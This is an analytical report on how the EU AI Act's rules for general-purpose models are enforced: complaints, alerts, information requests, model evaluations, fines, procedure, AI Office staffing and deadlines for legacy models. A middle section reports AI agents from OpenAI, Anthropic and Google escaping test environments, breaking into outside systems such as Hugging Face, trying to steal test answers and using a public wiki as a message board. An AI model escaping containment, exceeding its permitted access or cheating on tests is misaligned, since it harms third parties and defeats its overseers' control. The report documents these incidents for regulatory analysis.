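The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) went online on 31 July with a complaint form. The company must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, sign the form and email it to the AI Office in any official EU language, preferably with evidence. The Office then issues a reference number and treats the complaint as confidential.

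The company cannot complain anonymously, which may deter a small firm that depends on Larkfield's model. Even if the Office withholds the company's name, Larkfield may recognise its customer from the facts. The Commission also does not have to open a case or answer the complaint by a fixed date.

Individuals and other organisations have no equivalent channel for the model rules. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts complaints from anyone, but only about AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises. It expressly excludes Articles 53 to 55, which contain most of the model providers' duties. A newspaper publisher that cannot find a model's training summary therefore has no formal way to complain unless it also builds a product on that model, though it can write to the Office informally. This gap is strange because the Act requires the summary partly to benefit copyright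 holders.

The Commission also launched a whistleblower tool, as ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported on 31 July. People with a professional connection to a provider can use it anonymously to report potential violations that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. It may be more useful for enforcing the safety duties than the complaints channels, since customers rarely see a provider's risk assessments or security measures.

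### Alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. They took up their posts on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The model duties had therefore applied for ten months before a panel could alert the office. Uuk names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

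The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. It might suspect the latter, for instance, because a company has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and not notified the Commission.

An alert must give the provider's contact point, the facts and the panel's reasons. The Office has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre in *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. After informing the AI Board, the Commission can then use any of its powers to investigate. The alert does not establish a breach, and the provider has no formal right to comment on it at this stage.

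The panel cannot demand documents from a company directly, but it can ask the Commission to request them if it needs them for its own work.

### Requests for information

The Commission can request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. In the German company's case, it could ask Larkfield for its evaluation results in German and the documentation it gave to customers. The Commission has to state the legal basis and purpose of the request, what it wants, the deadline and the possible fines.

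Neither the Act nor the Commission's procedural rules set a minimum time for the reply. The Commission has to consider the circumstances, and it can grant an extension if Larkfield asks before the deadline and gives reasons. Larkfield's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but Larkfield remains responsible for errors in what they send.

The provider has to answer a request under Article 91, which has no equivalent of the simple request that a company may decline under the rules for AI systems.

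The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing to answer or giving a misleading answer, even if its model is lawful. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, stressed this in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum fine is the same as for breaching a safety duty. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, it is €60 million, compared with €20 million for misleading the Office about an AI system.

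### Evaluating a model

After consulting the AI Board, the AI Office can evaluate a model to assess compliance when the provider's information is not enough, or to investigate the risks of a model classified as having systemic risk. The Commission can then request access to the model, and must state its reasons, a deadline and the possible fines. Before the Commission requests access, the Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider about the provider's own tests and safeguards.

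*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out what access the Commission can request to evaluate a model. Besides the programming interface that customers use, the Commission can ask for access to the source code, the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the servers it runs on, and for the ability to change the model's internal state during a test. It can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, as long as that suits the purpose of the evaluation.

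The provider must not impose limits that seriously hamper the evaluators' work. If Larkfield allowed them only a hundred prompts a day, they could not run a large test, so the Commission can specify a minimum speed and capacity. It can also make Larkfield switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that its engineers cannot read the test prompts and prepare the model for them.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through ordinary EU procurement. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or funding, and any contracts with a model provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert.

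Larkfield may object in writing to an expert, for instance because the expert recently worked for a competitor. But the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the legal criteria. This is a strict standard for a company that has to show an outsider its most valuable secrets, although the experts are bound by confidentiality.

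The Next Web also reported that the Commission can demand to evaluate models before their EU release. Article 92 contains no approval step, and providers can release a model without waiting for an evaluation. It is less clear how far the powers cover testing before release. Uuk summarises a New York Times report as saying that the Act generally exempts such testing, and that this left the July break-in at Hugging Face in a "murky area" for enforcement.

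The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web. If the Commission's power to demand access under Article 92 had already applied, and one of the two grounds for an evaluation had existed, the Commission could have set a deadline and fined Anthropic for missing it.

### Measures, up to taking a model off the market

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" three kinds of measures where necessary and appropriate. A company that does not comply with a request can face a fine.

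The Commission can require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover the documentation, the copyright policy, the training summary and the EU representative. In the German company's case, the Commission could tell Larkfield to complete the documentation for its customers.

The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level. So if the AI Office cannot test a model properly, the Commission will struggle to justify ordering better safeguards.

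Finally, it can require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Article 93 sets no conditions for this beyond "necessary and appropriate". A withdrawal would also affect customers, since the German company's chatbot would stop working if Larkfield shut off access in the EU. Recalling a model with freely downloadable weights would achieve little, because the provider cannot delete the copies on other people's computers.

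The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with a provider before it asks for measures. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Larkfield, for example, might promise to test for cyberattack skills in ten languages and to block the most dangerous requests. If it broke that promise, the Commission could reopen the case.

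In an emergency, the Commission's implementing regulation allows it to take interim measures before proceedings have begun, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs prima facie evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

A provider might challenge this power in court because Articles 92 and 101, which provide for Commission rules on evaluations and fining procedures, do not mention interim measures. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only specifies how to do so urgently.

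### How large a fine can be

The Commission can fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently breached the Act's rules, failed to answer a request for information properly, ignored a measure or refused access to a model. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €200 million, the fixed sum decides:

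3% × €200 million = €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the percentage decides:

3% × €10 billion = €300 million, so the maximum is €300 million

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

The cap is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. The first company could be fined 7.5 per cent of its annual turnover, and Article 101 has no separate limit for small firms. The cap is also based on the previous year's turnover, so it is relatively low for companies that grow quickly. If a provider's turnover rises from €2 billion in 2026 to €10 billion in 2027, a fine imposed in 2027 cannot exceed €60 million.

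These are maximum fines. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. It must also take into account commitments the company made under the Code of Practice or in a structured dialogue.

Article 101 is vague about daily penalties. It mentions "periodic penalty payments" in the sentence on how to set the amount, but gives no rate and does not list them among the Commission's powers. The rules for AI systems set a rate and list the power. The Commission may therefore have less leverage over a company that keeps refusing to answer questions about its model than over the same company when the questions are about its chatbot.

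A company can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it, so an appeal carries some risk.

### The procedure before a fine

The Commission adopted its implementing regulation on 20 July 2026 and published it the next day. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers began. The gap had little practical effect because the Office did not send its first formal requests until two weeks later.

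The Commission can investigate a provider before it opens proceedings for a fine. Before imposing a fine, it has to send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. If Larkfield received the findings on Monday, 1 February 2027, the period would start the next working day, so the earliest deadline would be 22 February. The Commission can ignore a reply that arrives late.

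The reply may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes that contain only evidence. Three weeks is a short time to contest a technical evaluation, especially because Larkfield cannot see the Commission's file before it receives the findings. The Commission can set a longer period from the start or extend it later.

Larkfield then gets every document that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom Larkfield has named in advance can read the rest of the file without redactions, and they may not share the contents with the company. The Commission can withhold particularly sensitive documents even from them, and it does not disclose its internal papers. These rules protect the German company's secrets, but they may also keep some of the evidence from Larkfield's own engineers.

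The Commission can also set a deadline for Larkfield to mark confidential passages and explain why they are confidential. If Larkfield misses it, the Commission may treat the documents as containing nothing confidential.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings with a formal decision. If a downstream provider's complaint started the proceedings, the Commission must first let that provider give its views.

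The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continued, from the day it ended. A request for information, a request for access, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the five years. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting any time a case is before the Court.

| Event | Last day for a fine |
|---|---|
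| Larkfield ends a breach on 1 March 2027 | About 1 March 2032 |
| The Commission requests information on 1 June 2028 | About 1 June 2033 |
| The Commission keeps restarting the period | About 1 March 2037 |

Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

The regulation does not settle whether the Commission can fine a company for a breach that ended before 2 August 2026.

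### The AI Office's staff on 2 August

The AI Office had its forms and procedural rules ready, or nearly ready, when the powers took effect. It had also appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford, as chief scientific adviser, according to *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, a report by the Cypriot outlet Politis.

Staffing was the main concern. Days before enforcement began, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Henna Virkkunen had earlier said that the AI safety unit had more than 40. The figures are close, so they probably describe the same team, counted at different times or in different ways.

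Politis reported that 71 people worked in two units, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models. It expected about 40 more posts to become available during 2027. ABC News wrote of 38 additional people who "will begin monitoring AI companies", which suggests they were about to start work. Both reports probably refer to the same recruitment. If so, most of the extra staff were not yet in place in August 2026.

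Christoph called the Office "significantly underresourced" and cited a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even if the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. The real shortfall may be larger, because some of them will presumably also work on the rules for AI systems.

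Virkkunen gave the official reply to such doubts before August, when Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules on advanced models. Agence Europe reported her answer that the whole Office had more than 140 staff, that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also helped. In its FAQ, the Commission added that the Office had established "the structures and competencies" it needed to use its powers.

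The answer is reasonable on skills, but it does not address how many cases the Office can handle at once. Testing a leading model against its provider's wishes would probably occupy much of the safety unit for months. The Commission could bring in outside experts, but Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models.

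## How the powers were first used

In its first four months with enforcement powers, the European Commission sent formal questions to model providers and warned that it could go further. By 6 December 2026 it had announced no evaluation, measure or fine. It focused mostly on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests.

### The first requests for information

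The AI Office sent its first requests on Monday, 24 August, according to Mätzler. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed them to Euractiv that week but would not name the recipients.

The Commission sent one set of questions, about safety and security, to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they protected their models and physical infrastructure to prevent a person or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitored a model's use after release.

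The other set concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had either not published a training summary or not answered the Office's informal questions about copyright. Earlier in August, researchers in Dublin had listed 20 models without a summary, so the Office seems to have searched more widely than they did.

Some accounts, such as *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) from the German AI website KIberblick, put the number of providers that received any request at "more than 30". Euractiv uses that figure only for providers that received the copyright questions, so the total could be a little higher.

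Mätzler, who describes the same letters from the recipients' side, writes that providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their extra duties under Article 55. These are probably the safety questions that Virkkunen described.

The Commission left out some providers because, Virkkunen said, it had been in close dialogue with them for months. This fits the Office's stated preference for informal dialogue, and it saved a small team some work. But a company can be fined for a misleading answer only if the question was formal, so the Office had less leverage over the companies it was already talking to.

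### Whether companies had to answer

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". The separate rules for AI systems allow companies to decline a simple request, so a company lawyer could easily have concluded that a reply was optional.

Replying was compulsory, because Article 91 gives model providers no option to decline. Before August, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that requests for information would "become mandatory" once the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported. Euractiv also describes a reply as a legal obligation.

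It is less clear how soon a company that doesn't answer a request risks a fine. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request, and the company faces a fine only if it ignores that one too. But Article 101 lists failure to answer among the grounds for a fine and does not mention a second request. The two steps are therefore probably the Commission's own practice, and a company that waited for the second request could be fined before it arrived.

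### The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The requests went out during a series of accidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, for instance by running programs and using websites.

The best-known incident happened in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment during an internal test, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The models were trying to steal the answers to the test, according to The Next Web. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

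More cases came to light in September. On the 5th, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. On the 11th, researchers described an incident from May involving RubyGems, a site where programmers share software packages. RubyGems had closed registration for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI told the news agency AFP that its agents had only been trying to get internet access for harmless tasks.

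A week later Google announced that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had guessed login details it took to be part of the exercise.

### What the companies reported to the AI Office

What the public knows about incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic is patchy.

| Incident | How it became public | Report to the AI Office |
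|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and RubyGems, May 2026 | Outside researchers, 11 September | No formal report by 21 September |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's announcement, July | Yes, on a date that is not public |
| Anthropic and three organisations, summer 2026 | Anthropic's announcement, by late August | Documents supplied voluntarily; no formal incident report confirmed |
| OpenAI and the Graz wiki | OpenAI's confirmation, 5 September | Yes; the Commission confirmed it on 7 September but not when it arrived |

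Brando Benifei complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, but his complaint is hard to judge without the date of OpenAI's report.

The RubyGems case supports Benifei's point better. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but said the company had filed no formal report.

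OpenAI has two possible defences. First, the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, and OpenAI described what its agents did as harmless. The site's four-day closure to new users suggests otherwise. Second, OpenAI may not have known in May that its agents were responsible, though that would excuse not reporting only for the months before it found out.

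The May incident happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. If OpenAI had a duty to report it and still had not done so after that date, the Commission could act on that failure without settling whether it can punish breaches that ended earlier.

For the Graz wiki, the date of the report matters most, because without it outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadlines in the Code of Practice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier declined to say when the report came in, but he said such reports were not a box-ticking exercise and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. OpenAI's leadership had known about the agents' activity for weeks before confirming it publicly, according to reporting by The Next Web that KIberblick cites.

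*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argued that the Act did require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that it might not cover similar incidents in future. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observed that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI breaks out. That describes practice accurately. The duty to report is binding, but the company first judges whether an incident is serious, and the Office can question that judgement only if it hears of the incident some other way.

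### The warning of 11 September

On the day the RubyGems incident became public, a journalist asked the Commission about OpenAI's agents at its daily briefing. Regnier replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could evaluate models, require companies to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. KIberblick, which took the quotations from AFP, considered it new for the Commission to mention a recall in connection with specific incidents.

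Regnier was describing what Article 93 allows, not announcing a case. The Commission also declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU, according to the German technology outlet heise. The Commission can recall only models that are on the market, so it would have had nothing to recall if the agents ran on unreleased research versions.

The following week Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a pause in developing the most advanced AI to let safety research catch up. Asked about this, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, Soares reported. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen nevertheless announced that she would bring the leading developers together to discuss the pace of development.

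Officials were already testing some of the models. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to KIberblick. There is no evidence that this was a formal evaluation under Article 92. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model before the Commission gained the power to demand it in August.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

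On 9 October the AI Office's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to a European Commission web page. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one question was whether the models ran in environments they could not break out of.

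The experts warned that the leading developers were building increasingly powerful models with inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices, that many incidents might go unreported, and that more capable models tended to drift further from what their designers intended. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) describes these warnings in a summary of reporting by Euronews.

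Five days later, Luca Bertuzzi reported in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen spoke about the requests in Dublin the same day but, as Constantin notes, did not name the companies.

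Bloomberg later dated these requests to October, but the Office may have sent them earlier, since in mid-September the Commission had not said whether either company had received one of the August letters. If Bloomberg is right, the Office relied on voluntary answers about the Hugging Face break-in for at least two months after it could have compelled them. That was a long time to wait when a company's agents had just broken into another firm, though the Office did send binding questions once the voluntary answers fell short.

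On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, also sent both companies legal demands for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites.

In November, Maximilian Henning of the news outlet Rapporteur reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk's summary, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

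These questions overlap with those Bloomberg dates to October, so they may have been a second round or a fuller account of the first. In its August letters, the Office asked how companies generally protect their models. By November it was asking about particular events and their effects in the EU, which are the facts it would need for a case against a company.

### The position in early December

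On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. The Commission has not published the replies or said whether it was satisfied with them.

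Opening proceedings would start the process that can lead to a fine, but would not mean that the Commission had found a breach. Even if the Commission opened a case on 15 December and sent its preliminary findings the same day, the company would have at least 21 days to reply, until 5 January, so a fine before 2027 is practically impossible. A case about how a company secures its tests would probably take much longer.

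### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The main legal obstacle is that the break-ins happened during tests, before the models were on the EU market, as Euronews reported. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

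Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and that it is a stretch to say a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. The Act's definition supports him on the last point, because putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, or using it oneself, for its intended purpose. Breaking into other firms is not the intended purpose of a company's test agents.

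Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was more cautious, telling Soares that there was no clear consensus. He said that the Act was product legislation, built around the moment when a product reaches the market, and that using the powers on unreleased models raised complex questions of interpretation.

The Commission has offered two arguments for its authority, one of which depends on the effects of an escape. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but could once a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU.

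This argument is easy to understand but has little support in the text. Article 2(8) ends the exclusion when a provider releases a model, and does not mention accidental harm. It does keep testing in real-world conditions within the Act, but an escape doesn't fit the Act's definition of such testing, which is deliberate testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect data. Under this argument, a company also couldn't know before a test whether the Act applied, since that would depend on whether the model got out.

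The Commission also argues that the duties for models with systemic risk begin long before release. It told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training run until the provider retires the model. Bloomberg's sources made a similar point when they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

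The text of the Act better supports the view that it applies before a model's release, because two of its duties would make little sense if it applied only after release. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. Article 52 requires them to notify the Commission once they know that a model will meet the condition for systemic risk, which can be months before the model is finished.

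Both duties bind a "provider", which the Act defines as someone who places a model on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic are providers of the models they sell, but the duties apply to each model separately. If the model that escaped never reaches the EU, it is hard to say that the company had any duty under Article 55 for that model.

Suppose that Larkfield, the company in Toronto, is testing a new model in January 2027, and the model escapes and copies files from a German customer's servers. On Scannell's reading, the AI Act does not apply, though other laws, such as those against hacking, may. On the official's reading, the Act applies from the moment of the escape. If the duties cover the whole lifecycle, Larkfield should have been assessing the danger of an escape since it began training, and it could be in breach even if the model had never escaped.

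If Larkfield then releases the model in the EU in March, the Commission's position becomes much stronger. It could evaluate the model and ask for the risk assessment, which would have to address the escape. If Larkfield abandons the model, the Commission would have to rely on the weaker arguments.

This may matter in the OpenAI case. The Next Web named Sol, OpenAI's flagship, as one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in. By 7 August the Dublin researchers had listed GPT-5.6 Sol among the models that needed a training summary. If that is the same model, it was apparently available in the EU within weeks of the break-in, and the Commission could examine it as a product without first winning the argument about tests.

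Companies also use unreleased models for their own work, such as writing software, which is neither testing nor a release to customers. The Commission's guidelines treat some of this internal use as placing a model on the market. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out four ways to read Article 2(1), which defines whom the Act covers, as including internal use. It also examines the objections, especially the exception for scientific research, which it describes as complex.

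A company may argue that it uses a model only for research, even though its engineers rely on it every day to build products. The research exception becomes harder to defend as the company depends more on the model. But the summer's incidents happened in tests, so a ruling on them might not settle the question of everyday internal use.

There is a good policy reason to cover the period before release. Developers test dangerous abilities then, often before the safeguards are finished, and an agent that escapes can do as much harm as one that a customer misuses. But lawmakers wrote the exclusion to let researchers experiment without a regulator supervising them, and the Commission cannot remove it by interpretation. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question, and a case against either company could bring it before the Court.

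Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asked whether it should be enough for an AI company to say that it did not want an escape, or whether regulators should look at what it did to prevent one. The second approach fits the AI Act better, since the Commission can fine a provider for negligence as well as intent.

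### Calls for stronger action

In September, Risto Uuk, who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, called the first information requests necessary but not enough to enforce the Act. Benifei told Soares that the Office already had the legal powers it needed, including access to models, independent evaluations and recall. He wanted the Commission to give the Office the political backing, resources and technical expertise to use those powers at once. He also called for clearer rules and fines high enough to deter irresponsible companies.

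In a November open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others asked EU leaders to support the full range of steps after the requests, from evaluations to fines and the removal of models from the market. The signatories argued that the risk had changed fundamentally during 2026, because the latest models had gained dangerous cyberattack abilities and AI systems had attacked European computer systems. According to Uuk, they also asked the EU to back Canada's proposed international Technology Stability Board for AI and argued that their measures would help European companies.

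If the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic are inadequate, an evaluation should come next, as proposed in the letter. Article 92 provides for that situation, and outside experts could test whether the companies' new safeguards work. The case for removing a model from the market is weaker, because removal would punish customers and the company could go on testing unreleased models in the same unsafe way.

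Harshvardhan Pandit, a member of the Dublin team that assessed the training summaries, considers restricting market access one of the Act's strongest tools but pointed out a similar problem. A provider can say that it has fixed the fault, or that it has shut down the model and switched to another. He suggested checking whether companies keep their promises under the Code of Practice. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code, which commits them to reassess risks after a serious incident and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

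Pandit also proposed that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting a model off from the internet until the company has solved its safety problems. Cutting off access would address the cause of the summer's incidents more directly than a recall. But the Commission could order this only after an evaluation had raised serious concern, and it has not announced any evaluation.

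## Models released before August 2025 and the deadline of 2 August 2027

Many general-purpose models on the EU market are older than the duties that now apply to their providers. Article 111(3) of the AI Act requires providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 to "take the necessary steps" to comply by 2 August 2027.

Only models released in the EU before 2 August 2025 have the extra two years, so the last qualifying day was 1 August. The European Commission's web page about the guidelines describes the models without extra time as those released "after" 2 August, which leaves out models released on that day. Under the Act's wording, those models do not get the extra time either.

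The European Commission does not read "take the necessary steps" as requiring companies to start work well before the deadline, though the phrase could suggest that. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the Act "will apply from 2 August 2027" to these models. A company that has prepared nothing by December 2026 is therefore not yet in breach, but it has only eight months left.

### When an updated model is still the same model

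After releasing a model, companies usually train it further, extend it to handle longer documents and release it again, often under a slightly different name. The Act does not specify when such a model counts as a new one.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins when its large pre-training run starts. In this run, the model acquires its general abilities from a large amount of data. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, counts as work on the same model. The Commission adds that the extra time for legacy models covers them "throughout their entire lifecycle".

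The AI Office first proposed a stricter test in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025). Under that draft, a company that changed its own model using more than a third of the original training compute would have created a new model, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The final guidelines apply the one-third test only to companies that modify another provider's model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) concluded that further development by the original provider is "never a new model".

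The Commission chose a broad definition of a model because developers constantly derive models from one another, by distilling a large model into a small one, storing its parameters with less precision or merging the parameters of several models. This definition makes the safety duties stricter, since a provider has to keep assessing the same model for as long as it exists. It also makes the 2027 deadline more generous, because an update does not end the extra time to comply.

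The text of the Act gives some support to this reading. Article 111(3) does not mention changes to a model, whereas Article 111(2) makes the Act's application to older high-risk systems depend on a significant change in their design.

But according to recital 97 of the Act, models can be "modified or fine-tuned into new models", and the recital doesn't limit this to changes by other companies. The Commission's guidelines quote it, along with a general EU principle that a heavily altered product may count as a new one, but only to explain the rule for other companies. A court could also apply both to the original provider and decide that very heavy retraining produces a new model. Until one does, providers can reasonably follow the guidelines, since the Commission alone enforces these rules and has committed to its own interpretation.

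The Commission does not appear to have revised the test. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one passage and 18 July 2026 in another, but these dates are probably mistakes, because the content it describes matches the original text. The download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date and mentions no revision.

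### When another company modifies an old model

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

The guidelines do not specify what this means for legacy models. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models* (2025) concluded that if a company significantly changes a legacy model on or after 2 August 2025, the duties should apply to it, but only for the modified version. That is probably right, because the company becomes a provider by releasing its own version after the cut-off.

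Before the guidelines came out, Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) argued that every modified version of a legacy model should share the extra time. The law firm expected thousands of such versions in the EU and found it "farcical" that a small adjustment could bring duties when the original model had none. It argued that small companies would have to describe changes to a model that nobody had yet documented, and could face lawsuits over a modified version while the original developer was still protected.

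The Commission answered most of these objections without extending the deadline. A company that makes small changes is not a provider. A company above the threshold has to document only its own modification, including the new training data, so it does not need to reconstruct the original developer's work. The few companies that modify a model this heavily still risk lawsuits.

### Five cases

Suppose Brennick, a hypothetical company in Dublin, trained a language model called Aster with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and released it in the EU on 10 June 2025.

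| Case | Deadline under the guidelines | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Brennick leaves Aster unchanged | 2 August 2027 | Certain |
| Brennick trains Aster further and re-releases it on 12 November 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Fairly certain, though a court could disagree |
| Brennick carries out a new pre-training run and releases the result as "Aster" on 2 February 2026 | 2 February 2026 | Certain if it starts from scratch |
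| An American company has sold its model in the US since March 2025 and offers it in the EU from 15 September 2025 | 15 September 2025 | Certain unless a product containing the model reached the EU earlier |
| A French company trains Aster further with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP and releases its version on 2 March 2026 | 2 March 2026, for the modification | Likely |

In the second case, suppose the further training took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, half as much as the original. The April draft would have counted the result as a new model, so Brennick would have had to comply in November 2025. The final guidelines give it until 2 August 2027, more than 20 months longer.

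If Brennick adds another 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026, Aster passes the threshold for systemic risk:

6 × 10^24 + 3 × 10^24 + 2 × 10^24 = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The Commission expects providers to track the total throughout a model's life. But Article 111(3) postpones all obligations for providers of legacy models, apparently including the duty to notify the Commission of systemic risk. On a literal reading, Brennick could have a model with systemic risk on the market in 2026 and not have to assess its risks until August 2027. The guidelines do not address this situation, and it is the weakest point in the Commission's approach.

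In the third case, the old name makes no difference, because a new pre-training run starts a new lifecycle. It is less clear whether Brennick would be doing a second foundational run or further developing the first model if it trained Aster's existing parameters on as much data again. The guidelines define a large pre-training run by its purpose and by a "large amount" of data, but give no figure. Outsiders usually cannot tell the two apart either, because companies publish little about how they train their models.

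The fourth case depends on when the model was first released in the EU, which may have been before the company's own launch. If an American customer had built the model into an app and offered it in the EU in May 2025, the Commission would treat the model as placed on the EU market that month, which would make it a legacy model. The developer would be the model's provider unless it had clearly ruled out use in the EU, in which case the app's maker would be the provider.

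The fifth case turns on a simple calculation:

One third of Aster's training compute: 6 × 10^24 ÷ 3 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

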